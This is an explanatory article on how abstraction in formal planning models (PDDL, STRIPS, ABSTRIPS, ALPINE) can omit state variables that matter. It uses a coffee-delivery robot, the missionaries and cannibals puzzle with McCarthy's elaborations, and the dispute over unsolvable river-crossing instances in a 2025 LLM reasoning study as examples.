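# How abstraction in formalising planning problems hides variables that matter for the solver

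## What a planning problem contains and what abstraction removes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program, called a planner, can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. The planner works from a formal description of the situation, written by a person or, more recently, by another program. The description has to leave out nearly everything to keep the search manageable. A delivery planner that tracked the weather, the wear on each tyre and the driver's mood would have far too many situations to search through. Planning researchers call this removal of detail abstraction. Most of the removed detail does not affect the plan, but the planner cannot account for the detail that does, because it can only reason about features included in the description.

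### The parts of a planning problem

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (Russell and Norvig, 2021) defines a search problem by a set of states, an initial state, one or more goal states, the actions available in each state, a transition model that gives the result of each action, and a cost for each action. In the simplest versions, a state is only a label, and the transition model is a table with entries like "action 47 in state 7 leads to state 94". Planners use states that assign a value to each of several state variables, which are features of the world such as a truck's location. An action model describes each action by its preconditions (what must hold before it) and its effects (what it changes).

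A coffee delivery problem illustrates all of this. Poole and Mackworth's *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* describes a robot, Rob, that moves around a ring of four places: a coffee shop, Sam's office, a laboratory and a mail room. The state has five variables: where Rob is, whether Rob has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether Rob has the mail. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. The version below includes only the coffee delivery and is written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which descends from the input language of STRIPS, a 1971 planner that controlled the early robot Shakey.

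```
(define (domain coffee-delivery)
  (:predicates (rob-at ?l) (next-to ?a ?b) (sells-coffee ?l)
               (sams-office ?l) (has-coffee) (sam-wants-coffee))

  (:action move
    :parameters (?from ?to)
    :precondition (and (rob-at ?from) (next-to ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (not (rob-at ?from)) (rob-at ?to)))

  (:action pick-up-coffee
    :parameters (?l)
    :precondition (and (rob-at ?l) (sells-coffee ?l)
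                       (not (has-coffee)))
    :effect (has-coffee))

  (:action deliver-coffee
    :parameters (?l)
    :precondition (and (rob-at ?l) (sams-office ?l) (has-coffee))
    :effect (and (not (has-coffee)) (not (sam-wants-coffee)))))

(define (problem one-cup)
  (:domain coffee-delivery)
  (:objects shop office lab mailroom)
  (:init (rob-at mailroom) (sam-wants-coffee)
         (sells-coffee shop) (sams-office office)
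         (next-to shop office)   (next-to office shop)
         (next-to office lab)    (next-to lab office)
         (next-to lab mailroom)  (next-to mailroom lab)
         (next-to mailroom shop) (next-to shop mailroom))
  (:goal (not (sam-wants-coffee))))
```

The upper part is the domain file, which holds the action models. Words that begin with a question mark are slots that the planner fills with objects. The lower part is the problem file, which holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. If every action has a cost of 1, the optimal plan has a total cost of 4: Rob moves from the mail room to the shop, picks up a coffee, moves to the office and delivers it.

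A planner can find that plan by brute force, but brute force soon fails as problems grow. *Classical Planning* (Russell and Norvig, 2010), a chapter of an earlier edition of their book, describes an air cargo problem with 10 airports, each holding 5 planes and 20 pieces of cargo, where the task is to move all the cargo at one airport to another. The obvious plan takes 41 steps (load 20 pieces, fly once, unload 20). With about 2,000 possible actions in an average state, the search graph to that depth has about 2000^41 nodes. Planners therefore need a heuristic, an estimate of the distance from a state to the goal, to decide which states to search first. PDDL is appealing in large part because a planner can derive good heuristics automatically from the action models, but a gap in those models then carries over into the heuristic.

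### Two conventions that keep omissions silent

The initial state above does not mention `has-coffee`. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact the list omits is false rather than unknown, so the planner treats Rob as having no coffee. *Planning*, a set of university lecture slides (Bacchus and Lesperance, 2011), also includes in this assumption that the only objects are those the description names. If the modeller forgets to write `(sam-wants-coffee)` in the initial state, the planner gives no error message. It treats the fact as false, so the goal already holds, and it returns an empty plan.

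The other convention concerns change. Under the STRIPS assumption, whatever an action's effects do not mention stays as it was. Russell and Norvig write this as a rule for computing the next state. If s is the set of facts true now, DEL(a) the facts that action a makes false and ADD(a) the facts that it makes true, then

RESULT(s, a) = (s − DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a).

When Rob delivers the coffee, DEL contains `has-coffee` and `sam-wants-coffee`, ADD is empty, and every other fact in s stays the same. This keeps the file short, but it also commits the modeller to assumptions that the file doesn't state. As Poole and Mackworth point out, a rule that Rob keeps the coffee until delivering it implies that Rob cannot drop, drink or lose it, and that nobody can steal it.

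When both conventions apply, a file that leaves something out looks exactly like a complete file for a simpler world. For example, a model without a variable for battery charge is identical to the correct model of a robot that never needs charging.

Three named problems underlie these conventions. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate rule for every pair of action and fact. Brachman and Levesque (2003) give the example that dropping an object does not change its colour. A person knows this, but a logical theory does not include it until somebody writes it down. Rob's full model has six actions and five variables, which makes thirty pairs. In most of them the action leaves the variable unchanged, and the STRIPS assumption makes that the default, so no separate rules are needed.

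The qualification problem is the problem of listing every condition that must hold for an action to work. For example, Rob can deliver coffee only if the office door is open, the cup has no hole and the lift is running. John McCarthy used a river-crossing puzzle to argue that such lists can always be extended.

The ramification problem is the problem of representing an action's indirect effects. In the air cargo example, flying a plane also moves the cargo inside it, but basic PDDL has no way to write "and everything in the plane also moves". Russell and Norvig get round this by using *at* to mean "available for use here". A piece of cargo is not *at* any airport while it is in a plane, and is *at* the new one only after unloading. The model works, but a reader who takes *at* literally would get a wrong answer about where the cargo is in mid-flight.

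### Abstraction as a map between states

Let X be the set of states in a detailed model, the concrete model, and S the set of states in a simpler one, the abstract model. An abstraction is a map f : X → S that sends every concrete state to exactly one abstract state. It is surjective, which means that every abstract state has at least one concrete state behind it. The set of concrete states behind an abstract state s is

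f⁻¹(s) = { x ∈ X : f(x) = s },

and a planner that works in S cannot tell the members of this set apart.

The PDDL file above is an abstraction in this sense. It drops the two mail variables from the 64-state model, which leaves 16 states (four places, coffee in hand or not, coffee wanted or not). Each of the 16 stands for four concrete states, one for each combination of mail waiting and mail in hand. This loses nothing for the coffee errand, since no coffee action depends on the mail. But the same map f is useless if Rob's goal is to deliver the mail, because whether a variable matters depends on the goal as well as the world.

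Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, start from a looser definition, in which one concrete state may correspond to several abstract ones, and treat the map above as a special case. They also describe a common stricter requirement on transitions: every concrete transition must have an abstract counterpart, and every abstract transition must come from at least one concrete transition. Suppose an abstraction merges the states "Rob at the shop, battery charged" and "Rob at the shop, battery flat". The abstract model then contains a move from the shop to the office because the charged robot can make it, even though the robot with the flat battery may not be able to. A spurious plan is one that works in the abstract model but can't be carried out in the concrete model or in the world.

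Russell and Norvig offer a test that closes this gap and explain it with a traveller who must get from Arad to Bucharest. Their model is a road map of Romania in which a state is the name of a city and an action is a drive to a neighbouring city. It leaves out the travelling companions, the radio programme, the scenery, the police, the condition of the road, the weather and the traffic. One solution runs from Arad through Sibiu, Rimnicu Vilcea and Pitesti to Bucharest. Very many detailed journeys correspond to it, including one with the radio on as far as Rimnicu Vilcea and off afterwards.

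They call the abstraction *valid* if every abstract solution can be expanded into a solution in the more detailed world. It is sufficient that from every detailed state that counts as "in Arad" there is a detailed path to some state that counts as "in Sibiu", and likewise for each other step. The abstraction is *useful* if carrying out each step is easier than solving the original problem. "Drive from Arad to Sibiu" meets this condition, since an average driver can do it without further planning. A model with actions like "turn the steering wheel one degree left" would be too detailed, and the traveller would probably never get out of the car park.

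The validity test is useful, but it guarantees only that the traveller can get from Arad to Sibiu and doesn't limit the length of the drive. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* lists the condition of the road as irrelevant, although a few paragraphs earlier its traveller meets a sign that means "road closed". If the direct road is closed, the step still passes the test because there is a detailed path through Zerind and Oradea, but the drive is 297 miles instead of 140. Read strictly, "every detailed state in Arad" also includes states where the car has no engine, so a modeller has to decide in advance which states to count.

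The Rob example shows that a model can be valid without being much use. Suppose the modeller drops the variable for whether Rob has coffee, so that delivering requires only that Rob be in the office. The abstract plan is to move twice and deliver. If Rob arrives without coffee, a detailed path that satisfies Sam still exists (go to the shop, pick up a coffee, come back, deliver it), so the abstraction passes the validity test. But the single step "deliver" now stands for four actions that still have to be found, as many as in the whole original plan.

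### Four results of an omission

The validity test also fails to rule out a model with no solutions, since such a model passes trivially. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of planning domain descriptions*, showed that simple ways of abstracting a solvable real-world problem can produce a model that is unsolvable, or one whose solutions are incorrect in the world. They note that most researchers assume experts will find a suitable abstraction by intuition. An omission may instead only slow the search, or it may lead to a plan that succeeds but causes damage.

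Slower search is the mildest effect of an omission. Suppose the planner has the full PDDL model of the errand, but its heuristic ignores whether Rob has coffee. From the mail room, the heuristic estimates a cost of 3 (two moves and a delivery), while the true cost is 4. A search that always expands the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost will then expand six states before it reaches the goal, compared with four if the estimate were exact. The extra states are those where Rob is in the laboratory or the office without coffee. The plan is correct either way, because the planner checks each step against the full action models and uses the estimate only to order the search. An omission in an action model can be as harmless. In the blocks world, a standard planning exercise about stacking cubes on a table, Russell and Norvig consider leaving out the predicate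 that distinguishes blocks from the table. The planner then has some redundant moves to consider, which they judge tolerable because these enlarge the search without producing wrong answers. The slowdown can still be large. Bäckström and Jonsson recall a method for creating abstractions automatically that gave exponential speed-ups on some problems but, on others, produced plans exponentially longer than the best ones.

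Sometimes the planner returns a plan that cannot be executed. Rob's four-step plan is valid in the PDDL model, but Rob stops in the corridor with a flat battery because the model has no variable for charge. Missing preconditions cause the same failure on a smaller scale. An exercise in *Classical Planning* has students model a monkey that pushes a box, then notes that their action is probably wrong because an object that is too heavy will not move. This kind of failure is usually detectable during execution. If the robot compares what it senses with what the plan predicts, it finds that it is in a corridor when it should be in an office, and it can stop and plan again. A robot that executes its plan without sensing, which is safe only when the model is correct, would go on to the delivery step with nobody there to receive the coffee.

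A solvable problem can also look unsolvable. If `(sells-coffee shop)` is missing from the initial state, Rob can never pick up a coffee. The planner searches the four states it can still reach, does not find the goal, and reports that no plan exists. The search proves this for the model, but it is false for the real building. This error is harder to catch than the flat battery because Rob never sets off, so nothing happens that could contradict the model. The second half of the closed-world assumption can cause the same mistake. If the shop is shut and the laboratory has a coffee machine that nobody listed among the objects, the planner wrongly reports that no plan exists because it treats unlisted objects as nonexistent.

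Finally, a plan can reach its goal and still harm something that the model does not describe. Suppose Rob arrives and puts the cup down on Sam's papers, and the coffee soaks them. Sam no longer wants coffee, so the goal holds and the plan has succeeded by every measure available to the planner. Checking the robot's progress against the plan does not reveal the damage, because the check covers only the variables in the model, and these all have their predicted values. Planning languages do allow for safety requirements. Poole and Mackworth distinguish an achievement goal, which must hold at the end, from a maintenance goal, which must hold in every state along the way, and they note that maintenance goals often concern avoiding bad states. But a modeller can write "the papers stay dry" only after giving the model a variable for the papers.

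The *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* list the usual simplifications of classical planning, including a single actor, no outside events, no uncertainty and full knowledge of the state. They grant that most real environments violate these assumptions, but accept the resulting prediction errors as long as these are infrequent and have no severe consequences. That standard is sensible for coffee, but applying it requires an estimate of how bad the errors would be. The planner's model doesn't include the soaked papers, so for them the estimate has to come from someone who knows about them.

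## What the missionaries and cannibals puzzle leaves out of its state

Three missionaries and three cannibals stand on the left bank of a river with a boat that holds two people. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries there get eaten. All six have to reach the right bank, and somebody has to row the boat on every crossing. AI textbooks usually reduce this to three small numbers, which are enough for the puzzle as stated. Very small changes to the story make them insufficient, so the puzzle is a good first example of a missing state variable.

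### From named people to counts

Saul Amarel (1968), in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, used the puzzle to study how a problem's formulation affects the effort of solving it. He reformulated the puzzle five times, each time making the solution easier to find.

In his first formal version, Amarel named every person. For example, at(m1, left) means that missionary 1 is on the left bank, and on(c1, boat) means that cannibal 1 is in the boat. The actions are to load one person, move the boat and unload one person. Each of the six people can be in three places and the boat in two, which gives 3⁶ × 2 = 1,458 combinations, or 992 if the boat never holds more than two people. Amarel then merged loading, crossing and unloading into a single action. Nobody is in the boat between these actions, so the six people and the boat are each on one of two banks, which gives 2⁷ =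 128 states.

The merger removed the mid-river states, so the model can't check one of the rules in Amarel's statement of the puzzle, that cannibals must not outnumber missionaries in the boat as well as on the banks. Amarel proved that this check is unnecessary. If both banks are safe, the left bank has no missionaries, all of them, or as many missionaries as cannibals. A crossing between two such states can only carry cannibals alone, equal numbers, or more missionaries than cannibals, so the boat is safe too.

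The next version drops the names. A state is a triple (m, c, b), the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the left bank. Since m and c run from 0 to 3 and b is 0 or 1, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 triples. The right bank needs no variables because it holds everyone else. Each triple represents C(3, m) × C(3, c) named states, one for each way to choose the people. The initial triple 331 represents one named state and 220 represents nine. The total over all 32 triples is again 128.

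Counting people instead of naming them is safe here because people of the same kind are interchangeable. The rules depend only on numbers, so a plan still works if two missionaries swap roles throughout. Any crossing that is legal in the counts can be made by any people of the right kind on the boat's bank. The abstraction is therefore valid by Russell and Norvig's test, and filling in the names takes no search.

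Of the 32 triples, 20 are safe, and the boat can reach 16 of them. Amarel's search finds one of the four shortest plans, each of which takes 11 crossings.

| Crossing | In the boat | Direction | Left bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cannibals | right | 310 |
| 2 | 1 cannibal | left | 321 |
| 3 | 2 cannibals | right | 300 |
| 4 | 1 cannibal | left | 311 |
| 5 | 2 missionaries | right | 110 |
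| 6 | 1 missionary, 1 cannibal | left | 221 |
| 7 | 2 missionaries | right | 020 |
| 8 | 1 cannibal | left | 031 |
| 9 | 2 cannibals | right | 010 |
| 10 | 1 cannibal | left | 021 |
| 11 | 2 cannibals | right | 000 |

People tend to get stuck at crossing 6, which looks like a step backwards, although the only alternative is to undo crossing 5. The last reformulations use a symmetry. Replacing (m, c, b) with (3 − m, 3 − c, 1 − b) and reversing the plan gives another legal plan, so a program can work from both ends at once.

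### A bridge that nobody mentioned

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, accepted that the triple makes the search easy. In *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978), he asked how a program could get from the English text to the triple on its own and then solve modified versions of the puzzle. In the *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of his 1980 paper on a method called circumscription, he argued that the triple doesn't follow from the English text by ordinary logic.

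Some of the missing information is common knowledge. The puzzle's text doesn't include the fact that rowing across a river leaves the number of missionaries unchanged, yet Amarel's model relies on it whenever it computes the number of missionaries on the right bank as 3 − m. A modeller can add such facts explicitly.

The remaining omissions are harder to fix. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If the person posing the puzzle excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he hears the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might appear. The objections about the boat raise the qualification problem again because they concern omitted obstacles, whereas the bridge and the helicopter are omitted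 opportunities. The puzzle could state that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it. McCarthy calls this cheating, because people solve the puzzle without any such statement, and a version with no loopholes might amount to writing out the triple in English.

Circumscription is his alternative. It assumes that the only objects of a certain kind are those whose existence follows from the known facts. Since no bridge follows from the facts, there is no bridge. Applied carelessly, the same rule would also remove the oars and leave the boat useless. McCarthy avoids this by applying it to obstacles. General knowledge then includes a rule like

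boat *b* can cross the river unless there is some *z* for which prevents(*z*, *b*) holds,

and circumscription makes the set of such *z* as small as the facts allow. The puzzle gives no obstacle, so the set is empty and the boat works. If someone adds that the boat has a leak that keeps it from crossing, the set becomes {leak}, and the conclusion that the boat can cross no longer follows. In ordinary logic a new fact never removes an old conclusion. Reasoning in which it can is called nonmonotonic. The price is a language that treats "something wrong with the boat" as an object, which McCarthy expected some philosophers and scientists to resist.

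Amarel's triple has the same built-in default, that the boat works. Because the triple has no symbol for a leak, a modeller who learns of one can't withdraw the default without redesigning the state.

Some of McCarthy's colleagues suggested using probabilities instead, arguing that a bridge is merely improbable. He objected that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to the whole story about cannibals, so the probability of a bridge given that story means little. His second objection seems stronger. People settle on the normal reading, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they think of the exceptions, but they can assign probabilities only to possibilities they have already listed. Probabilities can therefore help them compare a leaky boat with a sound one only after they have thought of the leak.

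Circumscription doesn't put it there either, as McCarthy acknowledged. By convention, a puzzle's text includes everything relevant, so the solver can treat the result as a valid inference. With six real people at a real river, one would treat it as a hypothesis. In McCarthy's words, "in life it is a rule of conjecture". Elsewhere in the paper, he adds that a cautious program might look for further facts before carrying out a plan that rests on such a conjecture.

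### One oar on each bank

McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, turned the objection into a test for formal languages. A language is elaboration tolerant to the extent that a modeller can account for new circumstances without starting again, ideally just by adding sentences. He listed about 20 elaborations of the puzzle, most of which a person can understand from one or two English sentences.

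In one variant of the puzzle, there is an oar on each bank. One person can cross with one oar, but the boat needs two oars to carry two people. The 11-crossing plan fails at its first step because it sends two cannibals across with only one oar. Sending one missionary and one cannibal fails for the same reason. Somebody has to go alone, and it can't be a missionary, since that would leave two missionaries with three cannibals. So a cannibal rows over, picks up the second oar and rows back with both. All six people are then on the left bank with two oars, and the original plan works from there if both oars stay in the boat, for a total of 13 crossings. No shorter plan exists, because there is no other safe way to make the first two crossings.

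In triples, the trip for the oar is 331 → 320 → 331, which ends in the state where it began. Amarel's search abandons any line that returns to an earlier state, so it would discard the one trip the plan needs. Adding a precondition about oars to the crossing action would not help by itself, because the state has no variable for the precondition to test.

The missing variable is the number of oars on the left bank, *o*, which can be 0, 1 or 2 (oars in the boat count towards the bank where the boat is). A state is now (m, c, b, o), and there are 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 96 of them. A group of *r* people can leave the left bank only if r ≤ o, and the right bank only if r ≤ 2 − o. If the rowers always take every oar they can reach, *o* is 0 after a crossing to the right and 2 after a crossing to the left. The plan begins

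(3,3,1,1) → (3,2,0,0) → (3,3,1,2) → (3,1,0,0) → (3,2,1,2) → …

and continues as in the table. The first and third states now differ, so the search keeps the trip. The triple 331 had merged them, although two cannibals can cross from one and not from the other. This is how the 11-crossing plan became a spurious plan.

The repaired model also assumes that a lone rower may carry the spare oar. If each rower must take exactly one, the cannibal who comes back leaves the other oar behind, so each bank has one oar, as at the start, and the puzzle has no solution. McCarthy doesn't specify whether a rower may carry both oars, but he clearly meant to allow it, since he says that fetching the oar reduces the problem to the original one.

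In McCarthy's logical notation, adding oars to the puzzle takes one main sentence, which makes a crossing abnormal if the group is larger than the number of oars in the boat, plus facts about where the oars are. He thought it looked "a bit ad hoc".

### Other elaborations and what they cost

Suppose the biggest cannibal can't share the boat with anyone. The cannibals are then no longer interchangeable, so a single count of them may omit information the solver needs. It is enough to count the two ordinary cannibals and record separately which bank the biggest one is on, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 states. The puzzle can still be solved, in 15 crossings. McCarthy notes that it becomes unsolvable if the biggest missionary is the one who must travel alone.

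In another elaboration, a cannibal who is alone in the boat steals it with probability 1/10. The four shortest plans are then no longer equally good. The plan in the table sends a cannibal out alone four times (crossings 2, 4, 8 and 10). If each trip is an independent risk, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A different 11-crossing plan starts and ends with a missionary and a cannibal in the boat, so a missionary makes crossings 2 and 10. This leaves two risky trips and raises the probability of success to 0.81. McCarthy gives the answer as 0.9, which fits only if a single draw determines whether the boat is stolen at any point in the journey. He notes that the sentence is ambiguous between a theft on one occasion and a cannibal who always steals boats when alone.

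The elaboration with hats tests whether a program can ignore irrelevant details. All six people have different hats and may swap them. There are 6! = 720 ways to distribute the hats, so a model with named people grows from 128 states to 92,160, and none of the new distinctions helps anyone cross the river. McCarthy wants a program to find the plan as easily as if nobody had mentioned hats, for example by looking first for a plan with no swaps. But he also describes a version in which the biggest cannibal spares the smallest missionary if he is wearing the biggest missionary's hat, so a modeller can't assume that hats are always irrelevant.

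Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, tried 19 of the elaborations in a logic of action and time. They borrowed classes from programming, so that a rowboat is a kind of boat and inherits whatever is true of boats. To make the test fair, they wrote the basic model as if they didn't know the elaborations, with groups instead of individuals and a boat capacity fixed at two. They then handled each elaboration by adding classes or overriding inherited rules, without removing or changing a line of the original domain description. For the oars, they added a class of oars and a rule that a rowboat can't hold more people than oars. Their program found plans for 17 of the 19, including the 13-crossing plan. The other two (four missionaries and four cannibals with a boat for two, and missionaries who can't row) have no solution.

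That is a good result on McCarthy's main criterion, but the modelling took considerable work. To represent hats, the authors added a layer of individuals on top of the groups, which they admit is more complex than a model built from individuals would have been. They also rewrote the initial facts for each version. Several elaborations required changes to the controller, the part of the model that chooses actions. Its rule against wasted steps required some group to change size at every step, so they had to relax the rule to allow a stop to pick up an oar. The program also needs the length of the plan as an input, so it can't prove that the two remaining puzzles are unsolvable.

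Gustafsson and Kvarnström also had to decide what each elaboration meant. In one, the cannibals won't get too hungry if the strongest missionary rows fast enough. Their version makes the cannibals hungry as soon as he is out of the boat, which is workable but only one of many readings. McCarthy had wanted a program to draw on general knowledge of rivers and boats, but Gustafsson and Kvarnström supplied that knowledge themselves, one case at a time. *Abstraction as a Form of Elaboration Tolerance* instead formalised two well-known representations of the puzzle in a theorem prover that supports abstraction, so that a change need not mean starting over.

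### Crossings that no plan can solve

Changing the numbers is easy to get wrong, even though it looks like the simplest elaboration. McCarthy wrote that with a boat that holds three, four missionaries and four cannibals can cross, but five of each cannot. He added a correction in 2003, after Joohyung Lee showed that five of each can cross. Amarel's earlier paper had already included an 11-crossing plan for five of each.

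The same kind of mistake set off a public dispute about language models in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. One of the four puzzles was a river crossing with *N* actors and their *N* agents, in which no actor may be near another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The boat held two people for two or three pairs and three people for more pairs. Accuracy fell to near zero as the puzzles grew, and the researchers took this as a sign of fundamental limits in the models' reasoning.

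In this version the people are not interchangeable. Actors 1 and 2 are safe with agents 1 and 2 but not with agents 2 and 3, although the counts are the same. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tracks each person by name in its version of the puzzle, which gives 2^(2N+1) states for N pairs, or 128 for three.

Counting can still show that a crossing is impossible. If a safe bank has any agents on it, every actor there is with their own agent, so the actors don't outnumber the agents. Every safe arrangement is therefore also safe in the older puzzle, with agents as missionaries and actors as cannibals. If the older puzzle has no plan for the same numbers, the named version has none either.

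With six pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution. By Amarel's condition, the left bank must always have no agents, all six, or as many agents as actors. The boat can take at most three of the six agents at once, so the plan has to pass through states with equal numbers, and the first of these leaves at least three of each on the left. A trip that keeps the numbers equal can carry only one agent and one actor, so each return trip cancels the crossing before it. The left bank therefore always has at least four of each when the boat is there, and the boat can't take the remaining agents across together. With five pairs, the left bank can get down to three of each with the boat there, and the three agents fit in the boat.

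The original Apple experiments used a boat that held three people and included puzzles with more than five pairs. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that these larger puzzles have no solution, so no list of moves could have succeeded. They give the general condition that a puzzle with *N* pairs and boat capacity *k* is solvable if *k* ≥ 4 or *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1. The Apple study used the number of pairs as its measure of difficulty without checking that each size had a solution.

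In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. In their reply, they say that a boat for four, which suits larger groups, changes the structure of the puzzle, but they don't mention that the earlier instances were unsolvable. They maintain that the main finding survives because the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at three pairs but almost always solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle. This is a fair defence of the result for small crossings, but the failures on six or more pairs are no evidence about reasoning.

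Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then ran a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on solvable instances only, with two to 100 pairs and ten trials for each setting. It reliably solved the crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The retest shows that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. It doesn't show that Apple's models would have done as well, and the trouble with four and five pairs gives some support to Apple's claim that tightly constrained crossings are hard for such models. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which extends Apple's method of generating puzzles, checked solvability in advance. It confirmed that the crossing can be solved with at most three pairs for a boat of two and five for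 a boat of three, and varied the boat's capacity accordingly.

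## Planning first without some preconditions in ABSTRIPS

The modeller who left the oars out of the river crossing did not know they mattered, but a planner can also leave conditions out on purpose, record them, and put them back once it has a rough plan. Someone planning a trip does much the same when they choose the flights before working out how to get to the airport. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) describes ABSTRIPS, a version of the STRIPS planner modified to work this way.

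### Criticality numbers

ABSTRIPS gives every precondition of every action a number, its criticality. The user supplies a rough ranking of the predicates, and the program computes the numbers from that ranking and the action models. Preconditions that no action can change, such as whether a door joins two rooms, get the highest number. For each remaining precondition, the program assumes that everything ranked above it already holds and looks for a short plan to achieve it. If there is no short plan, the precondition gets the second-highest number. If there is one, the precondition counts as a detail and gets a lower number based on the user's ranking.

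Planning then starts with a high threshold. The planner ignores every precondition below it and finds a plan that satisfies the others. It lowers the threshold, which brings some preconditions back, and inserts steps wherever one of them fails. It repeats this until it has restored every precondition. If the planner can't repair the plan at some level, it returns to the level above and looks for a different plan there.

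ABSTRIPS ignores only preconditions. The goal and the actions' effects keep all their variables at every level, which causes problems.

### A closed door and a locked door

Suppose a robot is in room A and has to get to room B. One door joins the rooms. The numbers in brackets are criticalities, assigned by hand for this example.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the door from x to y | the door joins x and y (3), the robot is in x (2), the door is open (1) | the robot is in y |
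| Open the door | the robot is in a room beside the door (2), the door is unlocked (1) | the door is open |
| Close the door | the robot is in a room beside the door (2) | the door is closed |
| Unlock the door | the robot is in a room beside the door (2), the robot has the key (1) | the door is unlocked |
| Pick up the key | the robot is in the same room as the key (2) | the robot has the key |

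If the door is closed but unlocked, the method works well. At threshold 3, the plan is to go through the door. At threshold 2, the plan stays the same because the robot is in room A, as required. At threshold 1, the door has to be open and isn't, so the planner inserts "open the door" before this step. The new step changes only the door, so the rest of the plan still works.

Now suppose the door is locked and the key is in room B. The planner reaches threshold 1 with the same one-step plan. The robot needs the key to open the door, but it must go through the door to get the key. No inserted step can fix this, so the abstract plan is spurious. With only two rooms, the planner correctly reports that the problem has no solution. If there is a longer route through a corridor, the planner has to discard its plan and start again from the level above, wasting the work done at threshold 1.

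A plan can also go wrong when every door is unlocked. Suppose the door starts open, and the robot must end up in room B with the door closed. At threshold 2, the planner ignores the condition that the door must be open, so "close the door, go to room B" looks as good as the reverse order. When the planner restores that condition, it has to insert "open the door" between the two steps, which undoes the part of the goal it had already achieved. It can either close the door again at the end, for a total of four steps instead of two, or return to the more abstract level and try the other order.

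Sacerdoti reported significant increases in problem-solving power on his examples. A later test by Knoblock, in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, was less favourable. In one of his problems, a robot in a seven-room layout has to move two boxes, close two doors and finish in a particular room. Using the ABSTRIPS hierarchy, the planner closed a door and then planned to walk through it. It searched 1,631 nodes, compared with 259 for the same planner without abstraction, although its plan was shorter (19 steps instead of 25). On 200 random problems, the ABSTRIPS hierarchy made planning significantly slower. Knoblock concedes that the comparison isn't completely fair. He ran the hierarchies in PRODIGY, which follows one line of search as deep as it can, while STRIPS always continued from the most promising node and would probably have lost less time on bad abstract plans.

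### What dropping preconditions guarantees

A hierarchy has the upward solution property if every concrete solution has a matching abstract solution at each level above it. Josh Tenenberg proved that ABSTRIPS hierarchies always have this property. They have it because a plan that satisfies all of the preconditions also satisfies any subset of them. Dropping preconditions never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. If the planner proves that there is no abstract plan, there is no concrete plan either, a guarantee that Russell and Norvig's validity test does not give.

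The guarantee does not cover which abstract plan the planner will find. In the river puzzle, the model without oars also allows the 13-crossing plan, but Amarel's search would discard it.

The property in the other direction, downward refinement, is much harder to obtain. A hierarchy has it if, whenever the problem has a concrete solution, every abstract solution can be refined into one. The planner then never has to return to a higher level. The two-room problem has this property if the door is always unlocked and the goal doesn't mention it. Adding the lock and the corridor removes the property, because the route through the locked door is an abstract solution that can't be refined into a concrete one.

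The downward refinement property matters because the best-known argument for hierarchical planning depends on it. Suppose the planner can choose among *b* actions at each step and the shortest solution has ℓ steps. A search without abstraction may have to examine about b^ℓ sequences. Now suppose there are *n* levels and each step of a plan becomes *k* steps at the next level down, so that ℓ = kⁿ. Filling one gap costs about b^k, and the number of gaps grows from 1 to k to k² and so on. The total cost is

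b^k × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1)).

With three actions, four levels and two steps per gap, the solution has 16 steps. The search without abstraction covers about 43 million sequences, while the hierarchical search covers 9 × 15 = 135. If the number of actions *b* and the steps per gap *k* stay fixed, the number of sequences searched hierarchically grows only in proportion to the length of the solution.

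*A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* derives this reduction from exponential to linear search under assumptions that it describes as difficult to guarantee in general. The assumptions are that the planner never has to go back up a level, the gaps are small, filling one gap does not disturb another, and the finished plan is at most a constant factor longer than the shortest one.

### Knoblock's ALPINE and the Tower of Hanoi

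Knoblock looked for a property that a program could check directly from the action models, which he called ordered monotonicity. A hierarchy has this property if no refinement of an abstract plan changes a fact that the abstract plan has already dealt with. He compared this to designing a house, where settling the layout before the electrical outlets makes sense only if placing the outlets never forces a change to the layout.

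The plan to close the door and then walk through it violates this property, because refining it adds a step that reopens the door. So does the trip for the second oar, because it moves a cannibal and the boat, whose positions the abstract plan was supposed to settle.

Knoblock's program ALPINE builds hierarchies that have the property. Unlike ABSTRIPS, it removes a fact from the whole model at once, including the states, the goal and the effects. In its basic form, it assigns each fact to a level by two rules that hold for every action:

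- all effects of the action are at the same level;
- no precondition of the action is at a higher level than its effects.

To achieve a fact at some level, the planner uses an action that has this fact as an effect. By the rules, the action's other effects are at the same level, and its preconditions are at that level or lower. The same holds for any action that achieves those preconditions, so the chain of actions never involves a fact at a higher level.

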